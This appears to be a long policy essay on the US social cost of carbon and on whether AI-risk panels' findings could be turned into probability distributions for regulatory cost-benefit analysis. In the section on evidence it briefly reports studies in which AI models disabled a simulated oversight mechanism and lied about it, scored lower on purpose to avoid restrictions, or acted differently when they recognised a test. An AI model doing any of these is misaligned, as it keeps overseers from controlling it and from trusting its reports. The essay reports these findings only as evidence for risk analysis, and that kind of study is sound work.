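Even with the lower carbon value, whether repeal produced a net gain depended on the health estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan* attributes the EPA's new conclusions to three changes: the domestic scope, the discount rates and lower estimates of the health benefits from cleaner air. At a 3 percent discount rate, repeal would produce a net gain of $7.1 to $10.4 billion in 2030 if fine particles do no harm below the national air-quality standard, but a net loss of $4.9 to $11.4 billion if they do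 harm down to the lowest level measured in the health studies.

Officials could instead have lowered the number by changing the ECS distribution, as Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute had urged in testimony to Congress and in public comments. But the EPA would then have had to defend a scientific claim against the IPCC's assessment, which Peabody had failed to do in Minnesota. For the discount rate and the domestic scope, the EPA could cite guidance that the White House had issued 14 years earlier. It probably chose them partly for that reason and partly because they lowered the number more than the Heritage Foundation's lower ECS distribution did in DICE.

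Several federal agencies used the 2017 values, including the EPA in its 2019 replacement for the Clean Power Plan. GAO found nine states that called for using the older federal estimates and none that used the 2017 values.

In 2021 President Biden reconvened the working group, which again counted worldwide damages and used the old discount rates. The value went back up to $51 without any new finding about the climate.

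### The guidance of May 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14154*, which abolished the working group again and withdrew everything the group had issued. The order called the calculation illogical, politicised, poorly grounded in empirical science and without a basis in legislation. It directed the EPA to write guidance and to consider eliminating the number from federal decisions. Nine days later, the Department of Transportation stopped using the estimates, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

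On May 5, Clark (2025), by then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, set out the new policy in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Agencies should consider greenhouse gases only where a statute requires it. Even then, they should do the minimum required and count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Where appeals courts have required agencies to quantify emissions, they should report the tonnes but not convert them into dollars. Clark expected the cases that need a dollar value to be "few to none".

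Clark's legal argument was that agencies should use only the considerations Congress has given them, and that no Supreme Court decision known to Clark's office or the EPA requires them to quantify emissions or put a price on them. If an appeals court does require it, Clark said, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", in which the government declines to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

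Clark also argued that the uncertainties are too great. An agency that sets a highly uncertain dollar figure against concrete costs would mislead the public, reduce confidence in the government and make worse decisions. Clark listed eight sources of uncertainty:

- whether, and how far, human emissions are changing the climate
- how changes in the climate affect the environment and the economy
- how the climate and the economy interact
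- future economic growth in every country
- future world population
- technology that may reduce emissions or help people adapt
- how emissions affect the regulated businesses in the United States
- the right discount rate

None of the eight mentions climate sensitivity by name. The closest is the doubt about whether emissions are changing the climate, which goes much further than disputing the distribution. Even Happer, who held the least alarming view of ECS in the Minnesota case, accepted that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about a degree.

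The rest of the list reasonably describes what makes the number uncertain, and Pindyck had made several of the same points. The problem is using that uncertainty as a reason to leave the number out, as NHTSA did in 2006 before the Ninth Circuit rejected its reasoning. Clark's legal argument does not depend on this reasoning, and is stronger for statutes that never mention climate damage.

Greenstone, an economist who helped produce the 2010 values, told Friedman of the *New York Times* that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress questioned whether the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low.

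### Repeals without a carbon price

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards, including those for 2012 to 2016. When drivers' fuel savings were left out, the 2012 to 2016 standards had shown a net gain only if the carbon price was counted.

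The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the EPA justified the repeal with a new interpretation of section 202 of the Clean Air Act, which covers vehicle emissions. The Department of Energy's working group had argued on scientific grounds for a lower ECS the year before, but the repeal rested on what the statute authorises, which does not depend on the value of ECS. The EPA (2026) also gave economic reasons in a fact sheet. It expected lower compliance costs to let vehicle operators replace their fleets more often, improving efficiency, reliability and safety. It also expected the repeal to support jobs in the car industry and keep transport affordable.

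In the same month, the EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from coal plants. When it adopted them in 2024, according to Inside Climate News, it estimated $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits between 2028 and 2037, against costs of $860 million. Climate benefits made up 30 percent of total benefits, but costs were twice that total. Benefits would have exceeded costs only if the carbon price had been several times higher. Inside Climate News reports that the EPA did not weigh the costs to public health in 2026 either, so carbon dioxide was not the only pollutant whose harm it stopped valuing in dollars.

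In September 2026 the EPA repealed its carbon standards for power plants as well. Researchers outside the government still estimate the cost of the emissions that such decisions allow. Resources for the Future, for example, applied a social cost of carbon in its August 2026 study *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. But the federal government no longer has a working group to maintain a common value, so anyone who uses a social cost of carbon must choose which estimate and which ECS distribution to rely on.

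## Could a regulator do the same with the findings of an AI risk panel?

A regulator could not yet fit a probability distribution to findings on the most serious AI risks, because the international panels that assess those risks publish no probabilities. A distribution for losses from cyberattacks is more promising, since attacks happen often enough for a regulator to count them.

Two panels do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. One grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is its second assessment, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The other is a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against,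 according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Its first findings came out in July as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Both panels assess evidence and leave policy to governments. According to UN News (2026), governments can use the UN panel's reports when they develop policy, so a regulator who relied on them would be using them as intended. But the two panels are not independent, so a regulator should not count their agreement as two separate confirmations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first panel and co-chairs the UN panel, which repeatedly cites the first panel's work.

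### How the AI panels state likelihood

Both panels discuss "loss of control", meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. This is the wording a regulator would have to work from:

| Panel | Wording | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" | Any probability |
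| Bengio and colleagues | A risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | A probability and a measure of severity |
| United Nations | Capabilities outpacing risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | A probability, a date and a definition of "catastrophic" |
| United Nations | As AI systems gain agency, the risk of losing control "grows significantly" | A starting level and a rate of growth |

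AR4's statement on climate sensitivity was loose, but it set minimum probabilities, which the AI statements do not. The word "may" is compatible with both a one-in-a-million chance and near certainty. The UN panel's "grows significantly" gives a direction without a size, which puts it well below the fifth of the IPCC's six levels of precision, the level AR4 reached for climate sensitivity.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. Even the second view doesn't imply a particular minimum probability. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (an invented figure), a yearly chance of one in 100,000 is an expected loss of $100 million a year.

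The UN panel doesn't use a calibrated likelihood scale or give a probability of catastrophe. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point, so a regulator can't tell how many of them would defend any particular sentence.

Bengio and colleagues' table of cyber threats uses "likely" and "very likely" without defining them numerically. For example, AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. A reader used to the IPCC might assume this means a probability of more than 90 percent. The table also quotes another organisation's forecast that foreign influence campaigns will "almost certainly" become more sophisticated, and that organisation may use a different scale.

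The first panel also presents four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the last, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little consensus on which is most likely. In 2010 the Interagency Working Group weighted its five economic scenarios equally. A regulator who did the same with the AI scenarios would give the fastest one a 25 percent chance. No panel has endorsed that number, but the regulator could easily present it as the panel's.

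### What US law would ask for

Cost-benefit review would probably apply to general rules on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three bills before Congress in December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. If that regulator issued rules, Clinton's 1993 order would require it to assess their costs and benefits, unless Congress or a later president exempted it.

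The UN panel puts the annualised revenue of leading AI companies at more than $70 billion, so a rule that cost them 0.15 percent of revenue would cross the order's $100 million threshold for full analysis.

Blocking one model is different from writing a general rule. MONITOR would require developers to obtain approval before release, so an agency that refused approval would be deciding a single case. It would probably need evidence that the model was dangerous under the statute's test, but not a dollar value for the harm. Such a test depends on whether a risk exceeds some limit, so the upper tail and the limit set by Congress or the regulator would matter more than the average.

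The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version would set national standards for "assessments of catastrophic risk", along with audits and incident reports. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a revised version in November added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. But an assessment can be a description, a score or a list of tests passed, so it would have to include a numerical estimate of the risk only if the statute or the regulator's standards required one.

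*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, finds that the laws enacted so far in California, New York and Illinois focus instead on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A US regulator might well prefer that report to one from a UN panel that the United States voted against.

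Someone could ask a court to make an agency put a value on catastrophic AI risk, as the Ninth Circuit did for carbon dioxide in 2008, but the argument would be harder to win. The judges in the carbon case had a range of published prices, all above zero. For loss of control, an agency could point to experts who consider it implausible. Clinton's order also leaves room for benefits that are hard to measure. The agency would still have to explain why it ignored the experts who take the risk seriously, but it could give a written explanation instead of a dollar value.

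### The forecasts that do have numbers

Bengio and colleagues do report some probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, but these concern how fast AI will improve. In a pilot study, the institute asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

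To turn this into a probability of catastrophe, a regulator would have to add figures that the study doesn't contain. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent with progress that fast and 1 percent otherwise, the experts' 20 percent would give a total of 2.8 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), and the superforecasters' 8 percent would give 1.7 percent. Raising the invented 10 percent to 30 would increase the experts' total to 6.8 percent, so in this example the invented figure affects the result more than the disagreement between the two groups does.

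These forecasts also have a short and discouraging record. In another of the institute's studies, experts gave even odds that AI would solve 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult math test, by 2030. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath reached 88 percent in 2026, on a set that includes harder problems. One miss can't show that a group is badly calibrated, but the UN panel also notes that AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted, so both errors were underestimates of AI.

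Economic forecasts look more usable, because productivity is at least a defined quantity. Even so, the estimates in the UN report vary enormously:

- At the low end, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years.
- Intermediate estimates have it raising total output by 5 to 7 percent over the same period.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

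The UN panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median forecast for the United States was 1.2 percent a year by 2030. The panel describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth in its main text, but as productivity growth in a footnote. The difference is large, since productivity also grows for reasons unrelated to AI. A regulator would have to check in the survey which description is correct before using the figure.

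A modeller could use the survey's finding that most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI, so better forecasts of the technology would settle only a small part of the dispute.

Opinion polls can't supply the missing probability. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The result is evidence of public concern, which matters to a legislature, but it is little help in estimating the probability, and "moderate" has no number attached.

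### The climate chain, link by link

The 2010 calculation needed a defined quantity, several lines of evidence about it, a theory that suggested the shape of its distribution, a damage function, and a unit to price.

| Link | Climate in 2010 | Loss of control | Cyber losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | ECS, in degrees | An event with blurred edges and no date | Dollars lost or attacks per year |
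| Evidence | Several methods, all estimating ECS | Laboratory tests, trends and opinion | Incident reports, competitions and tests |
| Shape | Feedback formula | Three conditions that must hold together | Past frequencies, for common losses |
| Damage | Weak above about 2.5 degrees | None | Partial |
| Unit | A tonne of carbon dioxide | None | An incident, though rules apply to models |

#### The quantity

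ECS has a single value that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and the distribution describes our uncertainty about it. Loss of control, by contrast, is a future event, and Bengio and colleagues point out that its probability depends partly on where companies deploy AI, what systems they connect it to and what they permit it to do. If a regulator announced a 5 percent risk and companies responded by restricting their AI, that estimate would no longer be right. A usable estimate would have to specify a period, a definition of loss of control and a set of policies.

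Some quantities in AI are well defined. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 the best systems could complete tasks of about two and a half hours with 50 percent success, but only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes with 80 percent success. A regulator could put a probability distribution on future task lengths. But while climate models could convert ECS into temperatures, nobody has a formula for converting task length into a probability of losing control of AI.

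#### The evidence

Studies of volcanoes, ice ages and the warming since the nineteenth century all estimated climate sensitivity in degrees. The evidence on loss of control of AI has no common unit. In one laboratory study, researchers gave AI models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other studies, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible under particular conditions, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, let alone the chance that it leads to catastrophe.

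AI models can also often recognise a test and behave differently in it, which both panels regard as a growing problem. Climate scientists had trouble with aerosols and ocean heat, but measuring the planet's cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted didn't change how much it cooled. Access is another difficulty, since government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel.

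Researchers are still working out how to estimate the risk. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed loss-of-control risk assessment among the subjects that need research.

#### The shape

AI does have something like the Roe-Baker formula, at least for capabilities. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Starting from half an hour, three years of growth gives:

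| Doubling time | Task length after three years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 5.5 months | 47 hours |
| 4 months | 256 hours |

The doubling times are evenly spaced, but the upper result is 209 hours above the middle one and the lower result is 29 hours below it. Compound growth widens the upper side of the range, much as the feedback formula does for ECS. This is a reason to expect a long upper tail for capabilities if growth continues. Growth may not continue, though, and a long upper tail for capabilities wouldn't necessarily mean that harm has one too.

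Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions that must all hold for loss of control: AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. An analyst could estimate the chance of the first, then of the second given the first, then of the third given both, and multiply the three. If each chance is 10 percent, the result is 0.1 percent, and if each is 50 percent, it is 12.5 percent, so a fivefold disagreement at each step becomes a 125-fold disagreement in the result. Splitting the estimate this way helps people see where they disagree, but analysts would still need a probability for each step. In the climate case, scientists had published estimates of f from two sets of models.

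#### Damage and the unit

Climate modellers could at least extrapolate from moderate warming, but loss of control over AI has no moderate case to start from. The outcomes that experts discuss range from the marginalisation of humanity to its extinction, and present-day AI malfunctions are a different kind of event.

The lack of a unit is an even bigger obstacle to setting a price. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. The computing power used to train AI can be measured, but a price per unit of it would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become two to six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same amount of computing power would, after three years, do the work of 8 to 216 times as much today. The price would also treat a model that predicts protein structures the same as one that can break into computer networks,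 if both took the same computing power to train.

Even with a price, the regulator would need to know how much a rule reduces the risk. An engineer can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide an efficient refrigerator saves. But the UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

### Cyber losses

The method works better for cyberattacks, which happen repeatedly and cause losses that victims can report in dollars. Bengio and colleagues cite a security company's finding that attacks on industrial organisations using ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, rose 87 percent in a year. A regulator could fit a distribution to yearly losses much as insurers do for fires or car accidents.

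It is difficult to work out how much of the loss AI causes. Recorded attacks may increase because criminals use AI, because companies detect more attacks, or for unrelated reasons, and analysts can rarely separate these causes using incident reports. Bengio and colleagues think AI's contribution to data theft has been limited, but judge it "very likely" that AI contributed to the rise in phishing. Suppose yearly phishing losses rise by $1 billion. AI might account for $50 million of that or for $600 million, and "very likely to have contributed" would be true in either case. A cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of AI's share, not just the probability that the share is above zero. AR4's use of "likely" caused a similar problem because it left the upper tail open.

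Better data could narrow that range within a few years. The states' incident-reporting laws will help, and the Super Intelligence Force has asked an official to set up federal reporting as well. Tests of AI's hacking abilities also exist, though they measure skill rather than losses. One of them, CyberGym, tests whether an AI can reproduce known flaws in real software. The UN panel reports a success rate of 83.1 percent for the newest models in 2026, compared with 66.6 percent for the previous generation and 22.6 percent a year earlier. ECS did not change while scientists studied it, but a curve fitted to losses from 2024 would describe attackers with much weaker tools.

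AI also helps defenders, so it could raise or lower total losses. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for them. A rule that kept such models from attackers might also keep them from defenders, and an accurate estimate of the rule's benefit would subtract the losses those defenders would have prevented.

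A rare, very large attack is as hard to price as the tail of the climate distribution. Suppose routine losses average $2 billion a year and an attack on the power grid would cost $500 billion. Expected annual losses are $2.5 billion if the yearly chance of a grid attack is one in 1,000, and $7 billion if it is one in 100. In the second case, most of the total comes from an event that isn't in the data. A regulator could reasonably convert the evidence on common attacks into a distribution, then report the grid attack separately and state the probability it assumed.

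### Is a weak number better than none?

One could argue that the missing links make conversion illegitimate. The Interagency Working Group added a median, a cutoff and a curve to a statement that already contained probabilities, and critics could check each addition against what the IPCC had written. For loss of control, the regulator would have to supply the probabilities as well. If it then attributed the result to a panel, numbers that nobody on the panel had produced would be shielded from scrutiny by the panel's reputation. The IPCC's reputation had this effect in Minnesota, where the judge never examined the curve in detail.

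The opposing argument is that the climate links, especially the damage functions, were weak too, and the government used them anyway because leaving out the benefit would have counted it as zero. The same bias could affect AI rules. Companies can document their compliance costs, but there is no equivalent record of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, so an analysis that includes only solid numbers will tend to favour doing nothing.

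Both arguments are sound as far as they go, because they concern different things. The danger of counting a risk as zero is a good reason to take loss of control into account, but it doesn't justify any particular distribution or make a regulator's guess a finding of the panel. The gap between such a guess and the panel's findings is far wider for loss of control than it was for ECS, where scientists at least agreed on what they were estimating and roughly on its central value.

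A regulator can account for the risk without a probability distribution by using break-even analysis, which finds how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. Officials then have to argue that such a reduction is plausible, and this is clearly a judgement. The same calculation could use rough odds agreed by experts, which Pindyck proposed for climate catastrophes.

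Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes makes a serious weakness of this method easy to see. If the assumed loss is large enough, almost any rule passes. With an assumed loss of $1,000 trillion, the billion-dollar rule needs to lower the risk by only one in a million to break even, and no evidence could show whether it does. A rule could also increase the risk, for instance by slowing defenders. Break-even analysis is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the rule reduces the risk at all, and regulators could start collecting that evidence before anyone agrees on the odds of catastrophe.

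## How should an AI panel write findings that others may turn into distributions?

An AI panel should state the probability of upper-tail outcomes itself where it has the evidence, and otherwise publish competing estimates side by side without merging them. The riskiest format is the one AR4 used for climate sensitivity, a likely range with a central value. A regulator can fit a curve to those numbers and attribute it to the panel, even though they are not enough to determine the expected loss.

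| What the panel publishes | Who chooses the tail | How an update works | What governments could approve line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words without numbers | The regulator | The panel rewrites a sentence, and readers guess how far the risk has moved | Almost any wording |
| A likely range and a central value | The regulator | The panel changes the range, and the regulator has to refit its curve | Two or three numbers |
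| The same, with limits on the tail and a named centre | Mostly the panel | New percentiles replace the old ones | A few more numbers, with the most argument over the highest |
| A full distribution or set of model runs | The panel's modellers | New files replace the old ones | The method and some headline percentiles |
| Several distributions kept apart | The regulator, if it weights them | The panel adds, revises or drops one | The list of estimates and a description of each |

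The last column is a judgement, because no government has yet had to approve an AI panel's text. In the IPCC, governments review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments designed the UN's AI panel to be independent of them, but never settled how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

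The need for approval probably puts the most pressure on findings about the tail of the distribution. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, copy parts of the IPCC's process. It observes that IPCC reports often focus on expected outcomes because scientists can agree on those.

### Words without numbers

If a panel gives a range without probabilities, other people can still add them. Newbold and Daigneault, for example, assigned probabilities to the 1979 range for climate sensitivity, which had none.

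Readers also misjudge words that have official definitions. Fordham University describes an international study in which people read sentences from IPCC reports. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, but the vast majority took it to mean about 70 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

Even the scientists who write IPCC reports disagree about what the terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked contributors to AR6 what range of probabilities certain phrases conveyed. When a finding was "likely" with high confidence, half of the answers fell inside the official range of 66 to 100 percent. With medium confidence, only 18 percent did, although the definition of "likely" was the same. The scientists apparently moved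 their answers towards 50 percent when they had doubts about the evidence. The scoring was strict, since an answer of 60 to 80 percent counted as wrong. Still, an AI panel that rated both confidence and likelihood could expect similar confusion.

An AI panel should word small probabilities especially carefully, because calling a catastrophe "unlikely" could seem to dismiss a risk that the panel wants governments to prepare for. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean a probability of roughly 20 percent. But 48 percent of them thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". In another experiment, people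 inferred more agreement among scientists from "10–33%" than from "unlikely".

AI systems that summarise a panel's report won't remove the ambiguity of its probability terms. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of human readers. The models mostly interpreted the terms as people do, and their interpretations varied most for "possible".

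Numbers have problems too. People with weak numerical skills often misread them, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). And a word with a numerical range attached is still imprecise, as Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who advised the IPCC on this, suggested letting authors narrow the range when the data allow it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". If AR4 had given such a range, the Interagency Working Group would have known whether two-thirds was a fair estimate or only a minimum.

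But the main problem in 2010 was that the working group had to invent the tail of its distribution. It knew what "likely" meant, and better wording of the likely range would not have supplied the tail.

### A range and a centre

As an invented example, suppose a panel says that the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is likely (a two-thirds chance) to be between 0.1 and 2 percent, with a central value of 1 percent. A distribution over this probability describes uncertainty about which model of the risk is right.

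A regulator could represent the statement with three values, putting two-thirds of the weight on 1 percent and one-sixth on 0.05 percent. The remaining one-sixth would go to a value above the range, but the panel has not said how far above.

| | Mild tail | Severe tail |
|---|---|---|
| Low value (weight one-sixth) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Middle value (weight two-thirds) | 1% | 1% |
| High value (weight one-sixth) | 3% | 20% |
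| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe | $118 billion | $401 billion |
| Share of that loss from the high value | 43% | 83% |

Both versions fit the panel's statement, but their expected losses differ by more than a factor of three. A rule that cost $200 billion and removed the risk entirely would pass a cost-benefit test with the severe tail but not with the mild one.

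The panel could prevent this by saying that its central value is a median and also giving the mean. If the size of the loss is fixed, the expected loss is the mean probability multiplied by the loss, so the regulator needs only the mean. Where the damage curve bends upwards, as it does for warming, the panel also has to describe the tail in more detail.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3 percent. That may describe the typical case better, but it can't replace the mean in a calculation of expected loss.

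A limit on the tail helps less if it sets only a maximum weight. Suppose the invented panel adds that the probability is very unlikely to exceed 5 percent, which on the IPCC's scale allows up to a 10 percent chance that it does. This rules out the severe tail in the table. But the regulator could still put 10 percent of the weight on a probability of 20 percent and the rest of the last sixth on 3 percent, giving a mean of 2.9 percent.

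AR5's statement that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6 degrees had the same weakness, because all four of the working group's candidate curves would have satisfied it. If the IPCC had instead estimated the 95th percentile at about 6 degrees, the Roe-Baker curve would have been a poor fit. AR6 came closer to giving such an estimate with its very likely range.

### What the IPCC told its authors after AR4

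In November 2010, nine months after the working group published its values, the IPCC issued new instructions for writing AR5. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) states that information about the tails can be especially important, because an improbable outcome may do great harm. Lead authors were to give numbers for the tails where possible and describe them in words where not. If they knew enough, they were to publish a full distribution or a precise probability range, such as 90 to 95 percent, without the likelihood words.

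The note also limits when authors may use numbers. They should assign a likelihood only when their confidence in the finding is high or very high. If they can identify only the direction of an effect, they should explain their basis for it and why they don't expect the opposite. If the quantity is ambiguous or nobody can measure it, they should describe the evidence, how far experts agree, and what the outcome depends on.

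An AI panel that followed these rules could not give a likelihood for loss of control today, because the definition is not settled. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Under the definition in the previous section, people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The panel's definition covers much more, so a probability for one would be badly wrong for the other.

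Several of the note's other instructions would suit an AI panel:

- **Conditional findings.** Authors can assess a cause and its effect separately. A panel might have high confidence that an AI agent with certain skills and access could disable its monitoring, and little idea how likely anyone is to give it that access.
- **Ignorance.** "About as likely as not" must not stand for a lack of knowledge, because readers would take it to mean a probability near 50 percent.
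- **Group pressure.** Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they may stay too close to earlier estimates. The note suggests that authors write down their own judgements before they discuss them.
- **Severity.** Readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently when the consequences seem worse, which is a strong reason to print numbers beside any statement about catastrophe.

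Giving authors instructions doesn't guarantee that they will apply them consistently. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that AR5 applied the IPCC's uncertainty framework inconsistently and that the differences between the framework's scales remained unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing confidence statements on systematic reviews so that readers can trace each statement to its evidence.

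### Should a panel publish a probability of catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are guesses, because there are no comparable past events to count and no reliable theory to use. A forecaster can justify a probability with either. Car insurers count similar events, and scientists can use some of both for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size.

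A good forecasting record also can't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare risks a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

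Their other objection is political. A government that imposes burdensome restrictions owes people reasons they can examine, and a probability alone isn't such a reason. They add that officials tend to turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15 percent and considered this optimistic.

These are strong reasons to distrust any single figure, but they don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but they left the argument for this claim to a later essay. The claim is also a forecast, with the same lack of past cases to base it on.

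*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues for developing numerical methods because regulators otherwise have only qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act already asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them. Developers may therefore produce numbers whether or not an independent panel does.

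Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers would be weak. Nobody can check a model of catastrophe against catastrophes that have never happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Many models also cover only a few of the ways harm could occur, so their results may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A regulator who used such a result as a mean would understate the risk, so a panel should say when a result is closer to a minimum.

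The climate record shows that when a panel withholds a number, somebody else chooses one. The IPCC declined to give a 95th percentile for climate sensitivity in 2007, and three years later US officials were using 7.14 degrees. But if an AI panel endorsed a guess, the guess would gain authority that the evidence doesn't support. For loss of control, the better course at present is to withhold a combined probability, explain why, and warn readers not to treat the missing number as zero. The UN panel's September brief comes close to this, since it neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The case for publishing a distribution is much stronger for common cyber losses, where records exist.

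### Model runs and rival distributions

When a panel has a model, it should publish the runs as well as a range for each input, as climate modellers did with FaIR's parameter sets. The runs show how the inputs rise and fall together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume the inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Checking every pair of inputs quickly becomes laborious, since going from 5 inputs to 10 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

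Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 50 percent. If the uncertainties are independent, each step averages 30 percent and the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If the three probabilities are always all high or all low, the chance is the average of 0.1 and 12.5 percent, or 6.3 percent. A regulator given only the three separate ranges could not tell which answer was right.

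Governments would find it hard to approve a full set of runs line by line. They could discuss the method and a few percentiles, but not thousands of combinations of inputs. A full set of runs also implies that the panel agrees on one model, which it doesn't for loss of control.

Publishing several distributions makes that disagreement visible. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that a single interval can't do this. If a panel gives a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, every expert may be that unsure, or some may say 0.1 and others 0.9. More research might help in both cases, but in the second there is a specific dispute to investigate.

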